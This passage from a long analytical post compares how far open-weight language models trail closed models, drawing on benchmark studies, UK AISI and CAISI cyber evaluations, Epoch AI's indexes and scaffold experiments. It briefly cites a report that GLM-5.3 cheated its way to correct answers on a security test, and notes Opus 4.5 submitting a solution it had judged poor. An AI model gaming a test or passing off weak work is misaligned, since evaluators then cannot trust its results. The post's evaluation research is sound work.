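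Ihle and his colleagues suggest, while calling it speculation, that open models are even further behind on real work than on private benchmarks. They argue that every developer trains on tasks with checkable answers, and that benchmarks, including private ones, consist of such tasks. Large closed companies probably also have more varied data and more business customers whose use shows them what fails, and they may care less about benchmark scores. Lambert reports a weakness consistent with this. When he uses open models, he finds them less reliable with long contexts and has to clear an agent's history and start afresh more often than with Claude or OpenAI's Codex. That would hurt most on long tasks. This is one person's experience, though, and Ihle's study has no data on real work.

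### Does the public-private difference hold up?

The public and private benchmarks also differ in subject. When Ihle and his colleagues sorted the tests by category, the gap between open and closed models was clearly larger in reasoning than in the other categories, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. They think secrecy is probably the more important factor. However, the data would look the same if open models were worse at unfamiliar reasoning problems and the people who write such problems preferred to keep them private. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same models on benchmarks with public and private halves of equal difficulty.

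The scores also vary in quality. An appendix, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and the human authors lightly edited, traces who ran each test. Only six of the 17 tests have scores that one independent evaluator produced under comparable conditions. Three are public (GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's horizons). The public tests all consist of science or mathematics questions, so even a comparison limited to these six would not separate the effect of a test being private from the effect of its subject.

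Some of the other private tests may be less private for closed developers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its semi-private questions to closed developers' own servers when it tests their models, but it tests open models through third parties. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each supply two benchmarks, together half of the private group. If a closed developer benefited from this access, its model would pass thresholds too early and the gap would look too long. Nothing in the study shows that this happened. Degraded service from the providers that host open models would also lengthen the private gaps.

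The public benchmarks most likely err in the opposite direction, because a developer who reports a flattering score makes its model seem to catch up sooner. Many scores for older tests such as MMLU come from the developers' own reports. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Epoch's data had almost no Chinese open models, so Ihle's team added five results by hand from public or self-reported sources. Those five results account for every gap that an open model closed on that test.

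The study may overestimate the gap on private benchmarks and underestimate it on public ones. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than the "almost a factor of two" it reports, though it may still be substantial. Epoch also found signs that open models do worse on private tests.

### Missing models and an AI referee

Because no benchmark tests every model, the authors used Claude Opus 4.7 to screen the gap measured at each threshold. Claude rejected a gap if an important model missing from the benchmark would probably have reached the threshold before the closed or open-weight model recorded as first, and changed the gap substantially. The authors then accepted some of the gaps Claude had rejected, but did not reject any it had accepted.

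A closed company's model refereed this comparison of open and closed models, which looks awkward, but its reasons for each decision are published, so anyone can check them. The one-way overrides are a bigger concern because they put back the gaps that a missing model was most likely to affect. If the missing model was open, as it often will be on benchmarks that test more closed models, the gap is too long.

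Testing more closed models also gives closed developers more chances to pass early by luck. Ihle and his colleagues acknowledge this bias but don't correct for it. They suggest that a statistical model like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index could estimate its size.

The most obvious omission in May 2026 was DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a month old. ARC Prize had no official ARC-AGI-2 result for it. CAISI had run the test itself and got 46%, but Ihle left that result out because CAISI's conditions differed from ARC Prize's. In the comments, he agreed that a similar official score would have meant V4 Pro had caught up with closed models from November 2025 after about five months, and with older ones after eight or nine. Such results would have somewhat reduced the gap on private benchmarks, which already stood at 8 to 10 months. Ihle had expected V4 to shorten the gap more than it had so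 far.

The 110 gaps are also not all independent. They average six or seven per benchmark over about three years, and a single strong release such as R1 can account for several of them. The last few months of the private curve therefore depend on a handful of open models and the tests that happened to include them. The long gap in early 2026 is less certain than the low point around R1, which appears in both groups of tests and in METR's horizons.

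### The first sign in WeirdML

The claim that the gap is widening comes from an earlier post about WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, from around August 2025. WeirdML then had 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. In each run, a model had five tries at writing code for a task, and its best accuracy counted as the score. Most models got five runs per task.

Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took more than a year to match GPT-4 on these tasks. (The post dates GPT-4 to June 2023, three months after its release, because earlier versions couldn't take in enough text for the test.) In September 2024, o1-preview jumped far ahead. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months later and didn't catch up. R1-0528 narrowed the gap in May 2025 but fell short of o1, and the Chinese models that followed, from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, only matched DeepSeek.

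Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model in the post had matched its advance on WeirdML, whereas R1 had matched o1-preview on METR's horizons in 4.3 months. Secrecy can't explain the difference, because both tests are private and involve programming, and one clean evaluator ran each of them. Open developers may have had more practice at the routine software work that makes up much of METR's suite than at the careful thought about strange data that WeirdML requires.

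The post called its conclusions tentative and claimed only that the gap wasn't shrinking. The 17-benchmark study found the same trend with much more data, but WeirdML is also one of its eight private tests, so at best it partly confirms the post's finding. Lambert says open models are very far behind on WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 but unexpectedly strong on countless other tests. With fewer tests like those two, the study would have found a shorter gap on private benchmarks.

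*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post from Doubleword, a company that runs open models for customers, calculated the lag on 18 sets of results from Artificial Analysis and found no widening on average. The average lag stayed just under five months throughout, close to the study's figure for public tests. But on the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most other tests the lag grew moderately. Fast progress on coding would be expected if developers were buying and building coding environments, and it doesn't show how well the models do outside them. On 3 December, the date in the title, the best open model was still 93 days behind on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index.

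### Kimi K3 and the case for a narrowing gap

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, seven weeks after Ihle's announcement. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert wrote that the gap had fallen from a debated 6 to 9 months to "say 3-5 months", the closest open models had been since R1. He cited K3's high positions on several rankings, including third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but didn't calculate the estimate from a set of scores. He said he had expected the gap to grow as training became more expensive, so his estimate is more informative than the same one from someone who had predicted a smaller gap.

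Zvi Mowshowitz was more sceptical. In *On Kimi K3*, he guessed that the model was at least four months behind, with a median of six. He expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and noted that Moonshot had scored it at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than the leading closed models use on similar tests. He also cited an unofficial, preliminary estimate of K3's score on Epoch's index that fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If it is right, K3 was a normal step along that trend, delivered in one large release. Few people had been able to use the model yet, and he gave his guess wider error bars than usual.

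On the podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, discussed how each side in this debate picks the benchmarks that suit it. Brand had used K3 for his own programming and placed it at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out 84 days before K3, so his judgement implies a lag of about three months or more. He found K3's code simpler and easier to read than Codex's, but when he had Codex review it, Codex found edge cases that K3 had missed.

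Private tests give conflicting results for K3. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited*, a company blog post, uses the Vals Index. Vals AI runs every model in the same scaffold on private tests from finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding. Only Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than K3. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, as scaling01 notes, and Opus 5 came out after it, so K3 was 1.2 months behind by first crossing. This is the strongest evidence against the study's claim that the gap is much larger on private tests and larger still on professional work.

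Open-weight models look worse on a newer agentic test, Terminal-Bench's science edition. K3 solved 7.1% of tasks and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 solved 8.1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10.5% and Fable 5 solved 21.4%. By contrast, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed. Reviewers had adjusted the science tasks to challenge the newest frontier models, which should have lowered closed models' scores at least as much as K3's. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, so K3 was at least 1.6 months behind on this test. An upper limit on the lag would require scores for older closed models, and the 3.4-point gap between K3 and Opus 4.8 may amount to only a few tasks.

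The estimates for K3 conflict with the May study less than they seem to. Ihle's data ended before K3 was released, while Lambert and Mowshowitz judged it in the days after its release, when the lag is at its lowest. The study's figure also includes older gaps at lower scores, which make it longer than a lag measured at release. The lag on private tests may really have fallen from 8–10 months, and the Vals result supports this, but only K3's scores on the study's private benchmarks could show how much of the change came from progress and how much from a different way of counting.

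## Government and Epoch AI tests on software and cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, also test open-weight models, partly on tasks that developers have never seen. Both government bodies concentrate on cybersecurity, where defenders can use the lag to estimate how long they have to prepare. An attack on a computer network takes many steps that depend on earlier ones, so these tests include some of the longest tasks used to compare open and closed models.

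### UK AISI's narrow tasks and simulated networks

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with closed models on two kinds of test.

Each narrow task tests a specific skill, such as cryptography or working out what a compiled program does. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its average success rate. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience. Another 25 call for one to three years of experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. UK AISI has 96 such tasks but used 70 so that it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, each open model still matched the same closed models.

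The long tests are cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the average number of steps it completed. The range has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it is easier than attacking a well-defended company.

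| Open-weight model | Closest closed model on narrow tasks | Lag | Closest closed model on "The Last Ones" | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | at least 7 months |

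UK AISI's headline estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months. That fits both of GLM-5.2's results but only V4-Pro's result on narrow tasks. On the cyber range, V4-Pro scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best closed models on cyber tasks when it came out. An older closed model may therefore have passed V4-Pro's score before Sonnet 4.5 did, so V4-Pro's lag on the range is probably longer than seven months.

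For open models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It ran those tests internally and gives only that span, so outsiders can't check which models or tasks produced it. The 2026 figure comes from two models, one of which did worse on the cyber range than that figure suggests. The gap has probably shrunk on narrow tasks, but the evidence that it has shrunk on long attacks is weaker.

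The comparison also gives each model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. At list prices, a full range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. About 70 runs with V4-Pro would therefore cost as much as one with Opus, though extra runs help only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stops.

### Does the lag grow with task length?

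Short tests are much cheaper than long ones. If open models trail by the same number of months at every task length, testers can measure the lag on short tasks and apply it to work that takes a person several days. If the lag grows with task length, short tests understate how far open models trail on the long tasks that matter most for agents.

The lag grows with task length only if an open model's success rate falls faster, as tasks get longer, than that of the closed model that matches it on short tasks. METR found that a single slope for all models predicts results best, which is evidence against this.

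Both open models in UK AISI's analysis were further behind on the range than on narrow tasks, by two months or more. But two models are too few to establish a general rule, and GLM-5.2's result is fragile. Its lag was longer on the range because it matched Opus 4.5 there, while on narrow tasks it matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released less than three months after Opus 4.5. With a somewhat better average on the range, GLM-5.2 could have matched Opus 4.6 on both tests, which would have removed the difference. UK AISI says results on its other ranges were broadly consistent, but it treats all the range evidence as weaker because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

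It is also unclear whether the task's length was the problem. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. UK AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. GLM-5.2's progress up to step 11 fits one hard step at least as well as a general weakness on long tasks, because a model that was gradually losing track would more likely have fallen behind earlier.

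METR's early tests of DeepSeek showed a similar pattern to UK AISI's, with much longer lags on eight-hour research problems than on METR's mixed suite. In both cases, the long tasks were also a different kind of work. Separating the effect of length from that of subject requires many tasks in one field, sorted by how long they take people. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research did this with 291 cyber tasks and found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. The length of cyber tasks that frontier models could handle had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. The 5.7-month lag is a single average, and testing whether the lag grows with task length would require separate figures for short and long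 tasks.

### CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI's assessments also cover software engineering. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June and July. For the agentic tests, it used the basic ReAct agent from Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, with the same budget for every model. It downloaded the open models' weights and ran them on its own cloud servers with the developers' recommended settings. To check for faults, it first reproduced some of the developers' published scores.

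CAISI sets its budgets in weighted tokens. Each token a model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every input token, including text the scaffold resends, adds 0.02. For example, if an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, and resent history brings its total input to 20 million, it uses 200,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 715,000 weighted tokens. The limit was one million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. ExploitBench had a limit of 300 messages instead.

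The scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and, for Opus 4.6, from its evaluation of V4 Pro, published on 1 May.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | V4 Pro (April) | Opus 4.6 (February) | Opus 4.8 (May) | GPT-5.5 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 42% | 44% | 60% | 61% | 78% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 74% | 79% | 87% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 32% | 46% | 48% | 71% |
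| ExploitBench | 21% | not tested | not given | 38% | 41% |

In PortBench, a model must rewrite a whole command-line program in another programming language, and is scored by the share of hidden tests the new version passes. CAISI built the benchmark and keeps it private. SWE-bench Verified has 489 bug-fixing problems. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 hard security puzzles, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of them. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit.

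GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 by 4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 18 on PortBench. PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, which is a bigger job than fixing one problem as in SWE-bench Verified, so the difference could mean that open models fall further behind on longer work. But PortBench is also private, unlike SWE-bench Verified, and Ihle's comparison of 17 benchmarks found longer gaps on private tests regardless of task length. The PortBench result is therefore not enough to tell which explanation is right. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, well above its PortBench result.

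The PortBench scores give only a minimum for the lag. Opus 4.6 came out four months before GLM-5.2 and scored much higher, so GLM-5.2 was more than four months behind. Measuring the full lag would require scores for older closed models. GLM-5.2 also did no better than V4 Pro had about two months earlier, while GPT-5.5 had already reached 78%.

### How CAISI turns scores into a date

CAISI's method, like Epoch AI's general index (ECI), uses item response theory to estimate one ability for each model. But CAISI works from individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gives every task the same slope, so all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It reports the results on an Elo-type scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus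 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

On the same scale, V4 Pro was close to GPT-5, an older closed model released in August 2025, so CAISI put V4 Pro about 8 months behind. CAISI also fitted one straight line to the successive best American models since o1 and another to the Chinese ones, and the lines were roughly 8 months apart. These lines show a gap between countries, but the best Chinese models in the comparison have open weights and the best American ones are closed.

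Other estimates of V4 Pro's lag are much shorter. By DeepSeek's own results, it was level with closed models about two months old, and yaroslavvb's calculation from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gave 2.2 months. DeepSeek chose its benchmarks, whereas CAISI had committed to its own before seeing the results. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, also have tasks that developers can't easily train on, and V4 Pro did badly on both.

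CAISI's eight-month figure covers more than agentic work. CAISI gave equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and only the cyber and software tests need an agent. Among the other tests, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three in mathematics but trailed it by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, in abstract reasoning.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and equal to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI did not state a lag, but these matches imply about six months overall and four months on cyber. The fall in the overall lag from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is hard to interpret because CAISI lists no abstract-reasoning results for GLM-5.2, and that was one of V4 Pro's weakest areas. The two models scored nearly the same on software tasks.

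### Tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before anyone could download its weights. K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the most capable of them finished in six or seven runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

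On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a three-point difference between reports means little.

UK AISI and CAISI called K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models but did not estimate the lag in months. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider uncertainty interval than any other model's. In CAISI's earlier testing, GPT-5.5, which is 2.8 months older than K3, scored 41% on ExploitBench, so K3 was at least 2.8 months behind on that test.

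K3 seems to have trailed the leading models more in writing exploits than in sustaining a long attack, which does not fit the idea that open models are weakest on the longest tasks. Its ExploitBench score was 42% of theirs, while its average progress on the range was 60% of theirs. The two scales aren't equivalent, so this comparison is rough.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known vulnerabilities, and beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That lead is weak evidence about the gap between open and closed models, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had already called CyberGym essentially saturated in June, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for the test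 to separate them.

In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily account for the difference. Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, so on this measure GLM-5.3 was about four months behind a model that the public couldn't use. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that GLM-5.3's release was dangerous, so independent replication would be valuable.

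A test of longer attacks gives a less precise estimate of the lag. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and that closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 was eight months behind if it only matches GPT-5.2, and less if it matches a later closed model. Published results for closed models on these scenarios give the share of all runs that succeed (16.6% for Opus 4.8, for example), so they can't be compared with GLM-5.3's result, which counts scenarios completed at least once.

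Irregular also found that models can draw on code they remember from training when a test uses public software. In a separate exercise, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source software. Remembered code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also used remembered code, so this does not necessarily favour either open or closed models, but it makes such scores a poor measure of how well a model finds flaws in code it has never seen.

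### Epoch AI's cyber index

On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on its cyber version of the ECI, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On the general ECI, the average lag for early 2026 was four months, or six under a stricter rule, so the cyber lag may be no longer than the general one.

Epoch's cyber index combined about fifteen benchmarks when it launched in June. Most measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, and only one is explicitly about defence. A minority were long tests, including two of UK AISI's ranges, a set of 15 ranges that OpenAI uses internally, and Irregular's scenarios. The October version of the index was larger.

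Epoch took the June results from other people's papers, leaderboards and safety reports, and read some of them off published charts. Several of the benchmarks allow a single attempt, while others count a success within 8, 12 or 16 attempts. The fitted difficulties and slopes can account for this difference between benchmarks, but they can't correct for two developers running the same benchmark under different conditions.

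Some benchmarks contain tasks that no model could solve, so Epoch lowered the maximum score to 95% on CyberGym and 65% on ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities. It chose 65% because the ExploitGym paper estimates that only 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities allow a full exploit. Epoch found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

Estimates of gaps in months can be very uncertain. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. The range of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 therefore probably reflects only part of the uncertainty.

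Jumps like that one can also lengthen the lag. If open models keep following the older closed trend from 4 to 7 months behind, they will need 11 to 14 months to match a closed model that was 7 months ahead of that trend. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's ExploitBench result is a reason to expect open models to catch up faster, at least on one benchmark.

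Epoch's figure of six to seven months is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's. Counting back that far from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the newest closed models. UK AISI had already found that the older GLM-5.2 performed about as well as those two on narrow tasks. Unless Epoch counted from a later date, either Z.ai's models do worse against closed models on its index than on UK AISI's tasks, or GLM-5.3 improved less than its developer's scores suggest.

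### How the three designs compare

| | UK AISI | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | its own narrow tasks and simulated networks | software, cyber, science and mathematics, some private | cyber results from many sources |
| Who ran the models | UK AISI | CAISI | mostly developers and benchmark authors |
| Budget | 2.5 million tokens per narrow attempt, 100 million per range run | 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens on most agentic tests | varies by source |
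| Link to a date | closed model with the closest score | ability estimated from single tasks | ability estimated from benchmark averages |
| Lag | GLM-5.2: 4 to 7 months | GLM-5.2: about 4 months on cyber, 6 overall | GLM-5.3: 6 to 7 months |

Of the three, only UK AISI reports short and long tasks separately, so its results are the most useful for long agentic work despite its small samples. CAISI's comparisons between models are cleaner because it uses equal agents and budgets, but its cyber estimate for GLM-5.2 includes no simulated network. That may be why the estimate agrees with UK AISI's results on narrow tasks but not on the range. Both institutes found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 using different tasks, so the four-month lag on shorter cyber work is the best-supported figure in the table.

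Epoch's index is the broadest of the three, but it isn't an independent check on the other two because it shares tests with them. The June version included UK AISI's four levels of narrow tasks and its cyber ranges, as well as ExploitBench, Cybench and CVE-Bench, which CAISI's cyber estimate also used. An unusual result on any of these tests would affect more than one of the lag estimates.

### Why cyber may be a special case

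UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. One reason for caution is that developers may deliberately train cyber skills up or down. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Anthropic may have held them down in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If closed developers still hold cyber skills down, their public models will be worse at cyber tasks than at other work of the same difficulty, and cyber tests will make open models look closer to the frontier than they are in general. CAISI switched off the filters around American models for its capability tests, but that can't restore a skill that a developer left out of training.

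Open developers make such choices too. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai wanted a stronger coding agent and deliberately added training data and environments that also made GLM-5.3 much better at finding security flaws. Moonshot's K3 was comparatively weak at exploits, and The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, may be the reason. A model trained mostly on a closed model's answers will learn little about subjects the closed model refuses to help with.

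GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber tests but well behind it on PortBench, so a model's lag on cyber tests can be shorter than its lag on other agentic work.

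## How scaffold, provider and elicitation change the estimate

A time horizon describes a model in one setup. A better scaffold, a more reliable provider or a second attempt can lengthen an open model's horizon, and so shorten its lag, even though its weights haven't changed.

With trend conversion, multiplying the open model's horizon by f cuts the lag by D × log2(f), where D is the frontier's doubling time. With first crossing, the lag stays the same until the open model's horizon passes that of the next closed model, and then it drops in a single step. The table shows both effects for Kimi K2 Thinking, which had a horizon of 58 minutes.

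| Change in Kimi's horizon | Change in lag, D = 131 days | Change in lag, D = 165 days | First-crossing lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | +42 days | +53 days | 8.4 months |
| none | 0 | 0 | 6.7 months |
| 20% longer | −34 days | −43 days | 6.7 months |
| 50% longer | −77 days | −97 days | 6.7 months |
| twice as long | −131 days | −165 days | 3.0 months |

Kimi's first-crossing lag would shrink only if its horizon grew by more than 62%, past o3's 94 minutes. But a horizon 4% shorter would fall below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and add 1.7 months to the lag.

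Better elicitation helps closed models too. If it multiplies open models' horizons by f and closed models' horizons by g, the lag shrinks by D × log2(f/g), where D is the doubling time in days. At D = 131, an open model that gains 50% gets 77 days closer if closed models gain nothing, but only 42 days closer if they gain 20%. If both sides gain by the same factor, the lag stays the same under either method. Elicitation therefore biases the lag only to the extent that testers elicited one side better than the other.

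Most studies of scaffolds report the share of tasks solved, not a horizon, but METR's curve gives a rough conversion. It sets the odds of success on a task of length t at (h/t)^β, where h is the model's 50% horizon. If all tasks are the same length, multiplying the odds by r therefore multiplies the horizon by r^(1/β). Kimi's 50% horizon was 4.8 times its 80% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.88. Near a 50% success rate, one percentage point then corresponds to eight or nine days of lag, given a doubling time of D = 131 days. A point corresponds to more lag on a test with many tasks that the model always passes or always fails, because a small improvement in the model hardly changes its results on those tasks.

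### Open and closed models in the same scaffolds

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested whether METR's plain scaffolds were lowering closed models' measured performance. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with the same model in the simpler ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

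Anthropic and OpenAI built Claude Code and Codex for users who check in on the work, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a report that offered the user further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan and submitted its solution despite having found it poor.

METR therefore probably does not underestimate closed models' horizons by much when it tests them without their developers' own tools. But the check included no open models, and it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better. METR's researcher doubted that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon, though even a doubling corresponds to 131 days of progress.

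*AgencyBench* (2026) ran three closed and three open models in the same three scaffolds. Its tasks average about a million tokens and 90 tool calls. Each score is the average percentage of a marking scheme that a model satisfied on ten scenarios.

| Model | Access | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's agent kit | OpenAI's agent kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | closed | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
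| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open-weight | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | open-weight | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | open-weight | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

In AgencyBench's own scaffold, Kimi K2 Thinking scored level with Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 18 days later, so Kimi did not lag behind it. In Anthropic's scaffold, Kimi was almost 27 points behind. With each model in its best scaffold, the gap is 21 points, and most of it comes from a single result, Opus 4.5's 20.5-point gain in Anthropic's scaffold.

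METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Its result deserves more weight, because the paper's comparison covers only ten scenarios and has no margins of error. Still, the open models' scores also changed by 9 to 13 points between scaffolds. Kimi did worse in Anthropic's kit, while MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 did better. The paper suggests that the developers of those two models may have trained them to work with the kit.

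### Larger scaffold studies

Studies with more tasks generally find smaller effects. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 software tasks, using three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range on the 51 hardest tasks |
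|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 41 to 45 solved |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43 to 44 solved |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 21 to 32 solved |

The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved nearly everything, so the scaffold could make little difference to their results. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 11 more of the hardest tasks in OpenCode than in Pi.

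Other comparisons found effects of a few points. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models on 65 problems in three scaffolds. Average scores differed by at most 3.3 points between scaffolds, which was not significant, and by up to 12.7 points between models. The best scaffold again depended on the model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two Chinese models on 50 command-line tasks in three scaffolds. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored between 48% and 50%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. By the rough conversion above, those 8 points correspond to about 70 days, though the study's interval for the difference runs from 0 to 18 points.

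Vats and Golev also cite a similar test in which Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, scored 52.1% in one scaffold and 57.8% in another, a difference equivalent to about seven weeks of progress. If open and closed models both vary by amounts like these, a careless choice of scaffold could shift the estimated lag by about two months. Testing every model in several scaffolds should give a better estimate.

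Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports larger differences on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports scores consistent with this. GPT-4o's reported scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. These scores come from different sources, so they are less comparable than results from a single experiment. If the pattern holds, a poor scaffold lowers open models' scores more than closed models' simply because open models are weaker, and a test with little elicitation makes the lag look longer than it is.

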